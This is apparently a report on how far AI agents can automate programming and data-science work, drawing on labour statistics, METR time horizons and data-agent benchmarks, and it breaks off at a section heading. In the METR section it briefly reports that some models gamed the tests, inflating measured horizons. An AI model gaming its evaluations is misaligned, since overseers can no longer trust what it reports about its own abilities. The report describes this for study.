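# AI automation of programming and data science, and the job security of the people who do it

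## What do programmers and data scientists do, and what would it mean to automate it?

Programmers write code, the instructions that computers follow. Data scientists and data analysts use code to turn raw records, such as sales, hospital visits and sensor readings, into findings people can act on. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code and produce more of both on request, can now do a good part of this work. How this affects the jobs of the people who do the work, called practitioners here, depends on what the models can do and at least as much on what the jobs involve besides code, which is more than most outsiders suppose.

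### The occupations and their size

The US government sorts these workers into several occupations. Software developers find out what users need, design a program to meet that need and keep the program working. Computer programmers write, modify and test code. Quality assurance analysts and testers look for defects. Data scientists collect and clean data, fit statistical models and report the results. The counts below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics pages *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, *Data Scientists* and *Computer Programmers*.

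| Occupation | US jobs | Median annual pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,717,800 (2025) | $135,980 |
| Data scientists | 245,900 (2024) | $120,230 |
| Quality assurance analysts and testers | 187,600 (2025) | $104,300 |
| Computer programmers | 121,200 (2024) | $100,390 |

Together, these occupations account for roughly 2.3 million jobs, a little over 1 per cent of the 170.3 million in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). The median developer earns well over twice the US median of $50,980, so an employer who could automate the work would save a lot.

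The line between developers and programmers is blurrier than the table suggests. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes developers as designing software and programmers as turning those designs into code, and it says that writing code is not a developer's primary responsibility. In many firms one person does both. Data analysts have no category of their own. O*NET, the government's database of occupations, lists business intelligence analysts, who build reports for managers, under data scientists. Other analysts are classified under various business categories, so the official count misses some of them.

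### How the week divides

The most detailed recent figures on developers' time come from a single company. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in the United States and India in mid-2024 about how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities over the previous five working days. Communication and meetings took about 12 per cent of their time, coding 11, debugging 9, designing systems 6 and reviewing colleagues' code 5. The rest went on testing, security and compliance, customer problems, documentation and many smaller tasks. The developers said they would ideally spend about 20 per cent of their week coding. Only 8 per cent of the people invited replied, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive that may have displaced other work.

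Other estimates are higher. *The AI-Native Developer* (Choudhuri, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2026) puts coding at about 14 per cent of developers' time, but its survey of 484 developers is almost certainly the Microsoft one, so this is probably not an independent measurement. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) reports 16 per cent from a 2024 survey by IDC, a market research firm. The software company Atlassian also quotes 16 per cent in *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists*, apparently as background rather than as its own finding. The highest figure comes from the 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), who spent 29 per cent of a normal week writing code, 17 per cent in meetings, 14 per cent debugging and 10 per cent running tests.

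Much of the disagreement over how much of the week programmers spend coding is about what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* cites a finding of more than 60 per cent, but that includes debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). Writing new code seems to take between a tenth and a third of the week, and the share can pass half once testing and debugging are included.

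Comparable figures for data scientists are scarce, but their jobs also have a technical core with a good deal of other work around it. An analyst at a retail chain may discover that one shop records refunds as negative sales while another leaves them out, and then have to agree with both managers on what "sales" means before any model is worth fitting.

AI tools are already changing how programmers divide their time. In October 2024 and again in April 2025, Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers who used AI assistants for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), and 95 answered both times. About 82 per cent reported spending less time writing code. Some of that effort went instead into what Vella and Blincoe call supervisory engineering work, which means directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it. The engineers estimated their own time, and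 all of them had already chosen to use the tools.

### Why automating a task differs from automating a job

A task is one piece of work, and a job is the bundle of tasks that one person does. Suppose a café buys a dishwashing machine. If its kitchen porter also takes in deliveries, peels vegetables and mops the floor, the job changes but survives. If the café has four porters who each spend a quarter of the day washing dishes, the machine does one porter's worth of work. The owner might dismiss someone, leave the post empty when the next porter quits, or keep all four and start serving breakfast. The machine's abilities don't determine which of these happens. Only a porter who did nothing but wash dishes would clearly be at risk of losing the job.

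Computer programmers, as the official statistics define them, have a job closer to a single task, while software developers do a wider mix of work. As a rough calculation, if coding takes a share *s* of the week and a model did all of it instantly, output per person could rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*), because the remaining work would still take 1 − *s* of the old time. With *s* at 11 per cent that is 1.12, and at 29 per cent it is 1.41. If the model also took over debugging and running tests, the factor would be about 2.1, based on the 21-developer study, where the three tasks add up to 53 per cent of the time. These figures would be lower after counting the time people spend checking the model's output, and higher after counting the help models give with documentation, design and review.

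Two software builders writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly make the same point from experience. They say product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release procedures held up new features, and faster coding only adds to the work waiting at those steps. They quote Fiona Fung, a director of engineering at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that verification, code review and security have replaced writing code as her team's bottlenecks. These accounts describe mid-2026 and don't show that models will never be able to do review or security work.

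Employers can also change which tasks a job includes. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used an LLM to identify the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and label those that AI could speed up substantially. From the third quarter of 2023, the share of these tasks in advertised work fell. About 52 per cent of the fall came from firms advertising a different mix of jobs, and about 39 per cent from firms changing the tasks within the same kind of job. Advertisements only show how employers describe the work, but the result suggests that counting job titles misses a large part of the change.

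### Exposure, automation use and complementary use

Researchers studying which occupations AI might affect usually start with an exposure score, which measures how much of an occupation's work an LLM could do or speed up. The best-known method comes from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. The method starts from O*NET's list of tasks for each occupation. Human raters, and separately GPT-4, judge whether an LLM could cut the time each task takes by at least half. They rate each task as directly exposed, exposed only with extra software built around the model, or not exposed.

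For a data scientist, "write a query that counts last month's orders" would probably be directly exposed. Answering managers' questions from the company's own database would need software that connects the model to it, and persuading the head of sales to drop a product would be neither. If *D* is the share of tasks directly exposed and *E* the share that needs extra software, the occupation gets three scores:

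- a low one, *D*
- a middle one, *D* + *E*/2
- a high one, *D* + *E*

An occupation with twenty tasks, eight of them directly exposed and six exposed through software, would score 40, 55 or 70 per cent if the six counted for nothing, half or in full. It can therefore look mostly safe or mostly exposed, depending on which score a journalist reports.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines this measure with four others, ranks 831 occupations against one another and sorts them into four groups from "low" to "very high". It warns that none of this forecasts job losses. For example, the news site TechInformed pointed out that web developers fall in the "very high" group, yet the Bureau projects that their employment will grow by nearly 4 per cent by 2035. Customer service representatives are in the same group, but their employment is projected to fall by 5 per cent.

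The scores have two weaknesses that bias them in opposite directions. The three measures of what AI could do in theory, including Eloundou and colleagues', assume the capabilities of mid-2023 at the latest, so they understate what current models can do. All five measures also treat an occupation as a set of separate items and ignore how the hard parts can hold up the easy ones, so they overstate how much of a job a model could do.

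According to Wang and colleagues, the Anthropic Economic Index matches millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models to O*NET tasks. Its researchers then sort the conversations by how the person and the model divide the work. In automation use, the AI does the task in the person's place, as when someone asks for a finished script or pastes in error messages until the program runs. In complementary use, the person still does the task with help, for instance by reworking a draft with the model, asking for an explanation or having their own code checked.

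Anthropic's later measure, "observed exposure", reflects this distinction by giving more weight to tasks that people mostly automate. Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk* reports that computer programming is among the most exposed occupations on that measure. In other occupations, AI is often used for only a small share of the work. Lorica's *AI and the Job Market* (2026) puts AI use at about 21 per cent of tasks in the median occupation where it is used at all.

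Whether people use AI to automate tasks or to complement their own work doesn't tell us whether their jobs are secure. A developer who has a model write a whole function but remains responsible for the result has automated a task and kept the job. A team whose members all work faster with AI may need fewer members. Conversation records can't show whether jobs were lost, because they don't include who the user works for or what the employer did afterwards.

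### The parts of job security

Job security depends on both the risk of dismissal and the chance of being hired again, and the chance of being hired can fall while the dismissal rate stays the same. Suppose 1 per cent of employed practitioners lose their jobs each month and a quarter of those out of work find a new one. The share out of work settles where the two flows balance, at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.25), or about 3.8 per cent, and the average search lasts four months. If employers become choosier and only one in eight searchers finds work each month, the share rises to about 7.4 per cent and the average search to eight months. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is real. It is also hard to spot because, as Lorica notes, a position that an employer never opens appears in no layoff announcement.

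Pay is the third part. A worker who keeps a job while its pay falls behind prices, or who finds new work only at a much lower rate, has lost some of what the job provided. The fourth is the form of contract. Permanent employees may have notice periods and severance pay. Contractors and freelancers often have neither, and when a client doesn't renew a contract, nobody records a dismissal.

### From code completion to coding agents

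The first widely used AI tool for programmers, GitHub Copilot, appeared as a preview in 2021 and went on general sale in 2022. It suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, much as a phone suggests the next word. ChatGPT, released late in 2022, let people describe a whole function in plain English and copy the answer into their program. Coding agents followed. These are LLMs that work in a loop on their own, reading files, writing code, running it and correcting the errors. By 2025 several were on the market, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for traces of dozens of agents in 130,000 projects on GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's shared code. GitHub's *The new identity of a developer* describes advanced users as moving from producing code to orchestrating it. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*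 (2026), more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July 2026 estimated what share of their previous month's code agents had written outright. The average was about 47 per cent. Only about 22 per cent said agents wrote more than four-fifths of their code, and the share was higher among senior developers than among juniors.

Choudhuri and colleagues mention a prediction that AI will write nearly all production code within months. Some people in the AI industry go much further and claim that general AI systems, able to do most of what a person can do at a computer, will soon do the whole job, including the meetings and the judgement.

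## How much programming can AI models do on their own?

Company demonstrations are a poor guide to whether AI could do a programmer's whole job, because the companies choose what to show. The most widely quoted independent measurements come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives coding agents programming tasks to do on their own and calculates a time horizon for each model. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than a person on the tasks they get right.

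### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts from a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning (building programs that learn from data) and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, each with a result that a computer can score. METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into separate short ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour work, since a thousand people could share them out. Debugging a complicated system can count as a long task because each repair exposes another fault.

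METR then measures how long people take. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three testers finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the result is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed when checking the task.

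METR then connects the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and read the results, and adjusts the set-up on a small set of practice tasks. The resulting agent attempts each real task in six separate runs, and reviewers check any suspicious runs before the scores count.

Agents fail long tasks more often than short ones. METR summarises the pattern with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives a predicted chance of success for every length of task. One way to write it is

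p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, whatever *b* is. Reading off the horizon means finding the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent.

METR also estimates an 80 per cent horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two points determine the whole curve, with *b* at about 0.58. By this calculation the model would succeed on 91 per cent of five-minute tasks, 71 per cent of one-hour tasks and 33 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. It would therefore fail some easy tasks and finish some very hard ones, which makes it awkward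 to manage. For an employer who can accept one failure in five, the 27-minute figure is the relevant one, and somebody still has to catch the failures.

The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average across tasks. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. The model always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time.

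### From minutes to a working week

The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so its current figures for the earlier models may differ a little.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
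| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The pace of growth depends on where the trend line starts. METR found that the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The pace also depends on the tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and its estimate of the original GPT-4's fell by 35 per cent.

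By the spring of 2026, the test had few tasks left that were hard enough for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solves nearly every task, leaving too few failures to show where its success rate drops. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Some models also gamed the tests. eWEEK's report on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) put that OpenAI model's horizon at 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

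METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Its full title includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report from the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between the two recent doubling times METR estimated in January, so the trend seems to have continued at much the same speed. A working week is also longer than Cotra's median forecast in January, which was 24 hours by the end of the year. The one-week figure is imprecise because most of the human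 times for the new tasks are estimates.

Two outside reanalyses help show which of these results to trust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, tests how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation, but the horizons themselves changed considerably. Counting the testers who failed, whom METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between testers, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

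The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. This roughly held on the same 228 tasks, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so the growth in their horizons during those years probably overstates their improvement somewhat. Growth since then isn't inflated in this way.

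### What a long horizon leaves out

METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate every job, and gives three reasons.

METR's human testers start each task without context, like a new employee or a freelancer, and so does the agent. A developer who has looked after a billing system for six years knows which part breaks at the end of the month and why the tax module is risky to change. That person might finish in two hours a task that takes a newcomer eight. METR thinks its human times probably overstate what an insider would need for equivalent work, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't be relied on to replace a day of the insider's work. It is unclear how long this advantage will protect insiders, because firms can give agents documents, old bug reports and meeting notes that contain some of what insiders know.

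METR's second reason is that its tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, while it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. This gives programmers little reassurance, because METR is measuring their field, but it matters more to a data analyst who spends most of the week with a sales department.

Finally, the tasks are cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance fell substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of by an automatic check. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) adds that none of its tasks includes any back-and-forth with a person, such as a client who changes the requirements partway through. METR says the tasks therefore can't show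 whether a model with a three-year horizon could take over a three-year project with only the feedback a manager normally gives, or with none.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Code that scores as a success on a benchmark may still be unacceptable to maintainers, the people responsible for a software project. SWE-bench, a widely used test, asks a model to fix real problems reported in open-source projects and counts a change as a success if the project's automatic tests then pass. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed, citing code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

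For example, if a shop's website miscalculates delivery charges for islands, an agent could fix the fault by pasting the same special case into the code for the basket, checkout and invoice. The change would pass every test, but a maintainer would still refuse it because the next person to alter the delivery charges would have to find all three copies. If an agent passes the tests on 80 per cent of problems and maintainers accept half of those changes without further changes, it solves only 40 per cent of the problems to their standard.

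The other half may still be useful, since a reviewer may need ten minutes to tidy up a change that would have taken a morning to write. Maintainers also reject many human contributions, so the figure would have to be compared with a human rejection rate to show how far the models lag. It also describes models from before April 2026. The figure does support the shift from writing code to checking it described in section one, because automatic tests have caught only some of what a colleague would object to, and for now a person has to look for the rest.

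### Work with no automatic check

One reason AI has improved faster at programming than at other work is that code is easier to check. AI companies improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best when there is a quick and objective test, such as running the code or checking the sum. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

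In its November update, METR tried to measure some of that other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the exercises. In one, models designed new AI evaluations like those METR's researchers build, and the staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

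Of the two exercises, designing an evaluation is much closer to a developer's job. It means deciding what is worth building, guessing how it could go wrong and knowing when the result is good enough, all of which a senior developer does before anyone writes code. The models are getting better at this too. A year ago METR rated every attempt "clearly below the bar", whereas Claude Opus 5.5 now reaches "borderline above the bar". None of the designs was judged useful, though, so presumably a design can be just about acceptable and still not be one that a researcher would choose to run.

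There are only a few tasks of this kind so far, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. This evidence doesn't show that judgement will remain a limit for AI models. They crossed METR's bar within a year, though with so few tasks it isn't yet clear how much that means.

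### Agents on real work

Unlike METR, OpenAI has a record of what its own researchers ask agents to do during an ordinary day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results.

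A November sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), put numbers on this, and they are lower than METR's chart would lead one to expect. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports them:

| Human effort the task would need | Finished without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

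Progress in seven months was fast. But a logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the October figures with the bands set at three and six hours, crosses 50 per cent success at a little over two hours, while the best models now reach about forty hours on METR's own tasks. The comparison is rough because the human effort is estimated in both cases. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed what they hand over as the agents improved. If they gave better agents harder work, the success rates understate the gain.

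Success rates also vary widely around the averages. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded alone 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, and 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves a finished model to its users. Writing that code is core software engineering, in a large system where speed and reliability matter. OpenAI counted only successes without human intervention, so the remaining 75 per cent can include work that an agent finished after someone corrected it, which still changes that person's job. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, is therefore too harsh in treating all of the 75 per cent as failures.

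The writer and investor Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), that models manage far shorter tasks on real work inside OpenAI and Google than forecasts built on METR's chart imply. At 80 per cent success, he puts the gap at a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Faisal gives Naam's underlying horizons as 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The curve through OpenAI's October figures gives about 17 minutes at 80 per cent, so the OpenAI number looks sound, although the curve has to be extended well below the shortest tasks in the table to get it.

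The comparison that uses it is weaker. Naam's larger numbers are conversions from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks, not horizons that METR measured. Naam also acknowledges objections, including that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would lower anyone's score. Even so, the direction of the comparison agrees with METR's own warnings about clean tasks. The benchmark horizon is best read as an upper limit on what an agent does unaided in a real firm, and at present agents fall well short of it.

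Results on paid work outside the AI companies are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which were then the highest scorers on Epoch's index. Epoch is one small employer with its own idea of good work, and the result doesn't show how far short the models fell. But the study tested current models, which most studies of AI at work do not.

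Cost also limits how much work can be handed to AI models. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October at list prices, and $23,000 at the 90th percentile. The median American software developer earns about $520 per working day. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and its researchers run many agents at once on unusually demanding work, so most firms would spend far less per person. Still, a model may be able to do a task without doing it for less than a person would. OpenAI's researchers evidently think the agents are worth having, since the median researcher, asked a hypothetical question, would have given up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep them.

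### The share of code that AI writes

Technology companies often announce what share of their code AI writes, and readers tend to mistake this for the share of programmers' work that AI has taken over. The closest to an industry-wide figure for AI-written code is the average of about 47 per cent from the JetBrains survey.

A share like this shows how much of the code AI wrote, but not who decided what the program should do, who checked it or how long the checking took. It can also rise without anybody doing less work. Suppose a developer writes 200 lines a day by hand, then starts using an agent that adds 800 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would otherwise have written. AI now writes 80 per cent of the code, but the developer still writes 200 lines a day. The share can also understate a person's contribution, because 20 lines that settle a hard design question may be the most valuable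 work of the week.

Counting methods differ too. One company may count a line as AI-written when a programmer accepts a suggested completion, another only when an agent produced the whole change, and either may include code that somebody rewrote the next day. OpenAI's November publication lists lines of code changed among its measures of output, which is a similarly weak measure because duplicated code raises the count and tidying up can lower it. A better measure of how much programming a model has taken over is how much of its code goes into the product without a person reworking it. OpenAI's 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks is closer to that than any share of lines, though it covers one company's researchers and counts tasks finished without help, some of which may have needed fixing later.

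## How much data-science work can AI models do?

METR's time horizons come almost entirely from tasks whose results a computer can score, but data science projects often start with a question that can't be scored this way. For example, the managing director of a regional broadband company might see cancellations rising and ask the company's only data scientist why customers are leaving. Answering requires turning that request into a question data can answer, finding and querying the data, deciding whether to trust it, cleaning it, fitting and validating a model, separating causes from coincidences, and advising the director what to do. AI agents now do the middle steps well. They are weaker at the beginning and end, and the mistakes most likely to mislead the director produce no error message.

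### Turning the request into a question

Before working out why customers are leaving, a data scientist has to define what counts as leaving. The definition might include a customer who cancels broadband but keeps the phone line, or one who moved to a town the company doesn't serve. The data scientist also needs to know what the director is trying to decide, because a project about whether to cut prices should look different from one about repairing old cables.

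A model will write a sensible definition in seconds, but it may pick one without mentioning the others. Snowflake, which sells database software, gives the example of a request for "top-performing products", which could mean products ranked by revenue, profit margin, units sold or customer ratings. If the model guesses wrong, its query will still run but give the wrong answer. The director would be unlikely to notice, since a monthly loss of 2.1 per cent looks as plausible as one of 2.6 per cent.

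Benchmarks mostly leave out this step. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed six companies building data agents, which answer questions from an organisation's own data, and then built a test around the difficulties the companies described. They left out questions such as "why are my sales going down?" because these have no single stable answer to score against. The broadband director's question is of that kind, so the scores below mostly describe what an agent can do after a person has made the question precise.

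### Finding and querying the data

The company's cancellations are in its billing system, complaints in another database and connection speeds in a third. Combining them means writing queries, usually in SQL, the standard language for getting data out of databases. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, the best-known hard test of this, uses real companies' databases, often with more than 1,000 columns, and queries that can be more than 100 lines long.

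Newer tests include more of the messiness of real data work. Every question in Ma and colleagues' Data Agent Benchmark (DAB) requires at least two database systems. The same customer's identifier may be formatted differently in each, or the needed fact may be in a paragraph of text. *DataSpace* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) mixes databases with long documents and video, and counts an answer as correct only if the whole table of results is right. *DSAgentBench* covers the full workflow, including charts and predictive models, on a working computer.

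| Test | Tasks | Best score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spider 2.0-Snow (May) | 547 | 90% |
| DataSpace | 410 | 66% |
| DAB | 104 | 57% |
| DSAgentBench | 275 | 57% |

DABstep, an earlier test from the payments company Adyen, requires an agent to combine 138,000 transactions with 1,000 fee rules and a business handbook, according to *Do LLMs Dream of Discrete Algorithms?* (2025). The best 2025 result listed on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores, is 87.5 per cent on the easy questions and 45 per cent on the hard ones. Adyen has since stopped validating new entries to its *DABStep Leaderboard* while it prepares a second version.

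The 90 per cent score on Spider is a big advance on two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview, which scored 13 and 24 per cent on the same leaderboard. But the answer key has been unreliable. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked the 121 Spider examples with public reference queries and found errors or ambiguities in 62.8 per cent. In one, the annotators had swapped latitude and longitude. People also write queries that run but are wrong, and their colleagues miss them. Spider's makers had corrected 45 per cent of the examples in one round of checking and 5 per cent in another before the audit, and they revised their reference queries after it, so it isn't clear how many errors remain.

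DAB gives the better idea of how agents fail. Ma and colleagues found that agents usually chose the right data. Of the wrong answers, 57 per cent came from carrying out a good plan badly and 31 per cent from a bad plan. These percentages are rough, because a model sorted the errors and fully agreed with a human reviewer on only 20 of 30 cases. One agent searched medical records for "MALE", which also matched "FEMALE", and so mislabelled patients. Another averaged books' average ratings instead of the ratings in the individual reviews. The broadband company would make the same mistake if it averaged the loss rates of a village and a city as though they had equal numbers of customers.

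DAB has no score for human analysts, although two of its authors independently solved every question. The three agents it tested used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all have successors, so 57 per cent probably understates what the newest models can do. The whole evaluation cost $4,346 for 4,680 attempts, or about 93 cents each, roughly what the median American data scientist earns in a minute.

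### Judging whether the data can be trusted

Suppose the broadband company moved to a new billing system in June, and the move changed the date of every earlier cancellation to 1 June. A query for cancellations by month would run without errors but show a false spike in June. The company might also have a year-old backup of the customer table with nearly the same name as the current one.

*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies where old copies of tables remain next to the current ones and memos change how the company counts revenue. Models that saw only the names of tables and columns failed. Retrieving a single document raised accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points, and letting the agent search in several steps added another 12 to 20. The best agents matched the reference answer in up to 94 per cent of runs. All the models still made mistakes on harder questions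 that combined several events or depended on what was true at a particular date.

Agents can therefore cope well when somebody has written the rule down, but otherwise they may not look for it. One of DAB's datasets covers US government contracts, and Ma and colleagues had corrupted the contract numbers. Agents that had a hint about the corruption worked through it row by row. Without the hint, they made far fewer checks, never discovered the problem and returned wrong answers. Removing the hints changed average accuracy across the benchmark by at most 4 points, so agents don't always fail this way, but the director couldn't see this kind of failure.

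Running the agent again is a weak safeguard against errors. DAB's best agent answered 57 per cent of questions correctly on one attempt, and 70 per cent correctly at least once in five attempts. If every attempt at every question had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the agent would have answered about 98.5 per cent (1 − 0.43⁵) correctly at least once. Instead, it failed 30 per cent of the questions on all five attempts.

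Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *A Design Space for Data Agents*, found a related problem in the winning entry at KDD Cup 2026, a contest that used DataSpace as its test. The system voted on which tables to use. On 5 of 33 tasks it left out a table on the reference list. In two of those cases the missing table got no votes in any of five rounds, so agreement between rounds did not mean that the selection was complete.

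### Cleaning the data and fitting a model

Cleaning data means removing duplicates, fixing dates and deciding what to do with missing values. Agents do the routine part quickly, but they tend to write fixed search patterns even when people wrote the text in many different ways. No agent solved any of DAB's questions about patents, where dates appear in forms such as "March the 18th, 2019" and the patterns didn't cover them all.

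The data scientist can then fit a model that estimates each customer's chance of leaving. The usual method is to fit it on some customers and test it on others. A common score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen leaver a higher risk than a randomly chosen stayer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Agents are strongest at building predictive models. In March 2026, the website Kaggle ran a contest to predict which telecom customers would leave. The winner, writing for the chip maker NVIDIA, describes guiding LLM agents through the work and combining 150 models chosen from 850. According to 4o4 AI, the agents wrote over 600,000 lines of code. A data scientist working alone without agents would probably not have tried 850 models.

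MLE-bench, which OpenAI built from 75 past Kaggle contests, tests agents without giving them a guide. An agent wins a medal if its predictions would have cleared the medal threshold on the contest's human leaderboard (*Praxist*, 2026). This is one of the few tests here with a human baseline, and a demanding one. The AI company Dalpha reports that its *Cobra Agent*, given 24 hours per contest, won medals in 79 per cent of them, including 86 per cent of the easiest group and 62 per cent of the hardest. *ScienceFlow* (2026) lists lower scores for other 2026 systems, with one at 65 per cent under a 12-hour limit and another at 51 per cent.

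Results from past contests may overstate the agents' ability, because a model could have seen discussions of the winning solutions in its training data. New contests avoid that problem, but people steered the agents in the ones described here. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Lukyanenko reports finishing 93rd out of more than 6,000 teams. Agents wrote essentially all of the code, and Lukyanenko chose what to try next.

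Contest entrants also get a finished question, a prepared dataset and a score, so the organisers have already done the first few steps in the broadband example. One common mistake can even raise the score. Suppose the customer table records the date each departing customer returned their router. A model that uses this column will predict departures almost perfectly, but it will be useless to the company, which learns the date only after the customer has gone. Testing on unseen customers doesn't catch this mistake, which data scientists call leakage, because the column reveals the answer for them too.

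Leakage seems to be common in agents' work. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a set of AI-written summaries of a research paper, reports that most agent solutions to 220 data-science tasks contained at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or poor validation. Stronger models didn't avoid the problem, and leakage was associated with higher scores. An experienced data scientist would distrust an AUC of 0.99 for customer behaviour, but a manager would probably welcome it and discover the problem months later, when the predictions failed.

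### Separating cause from correlation

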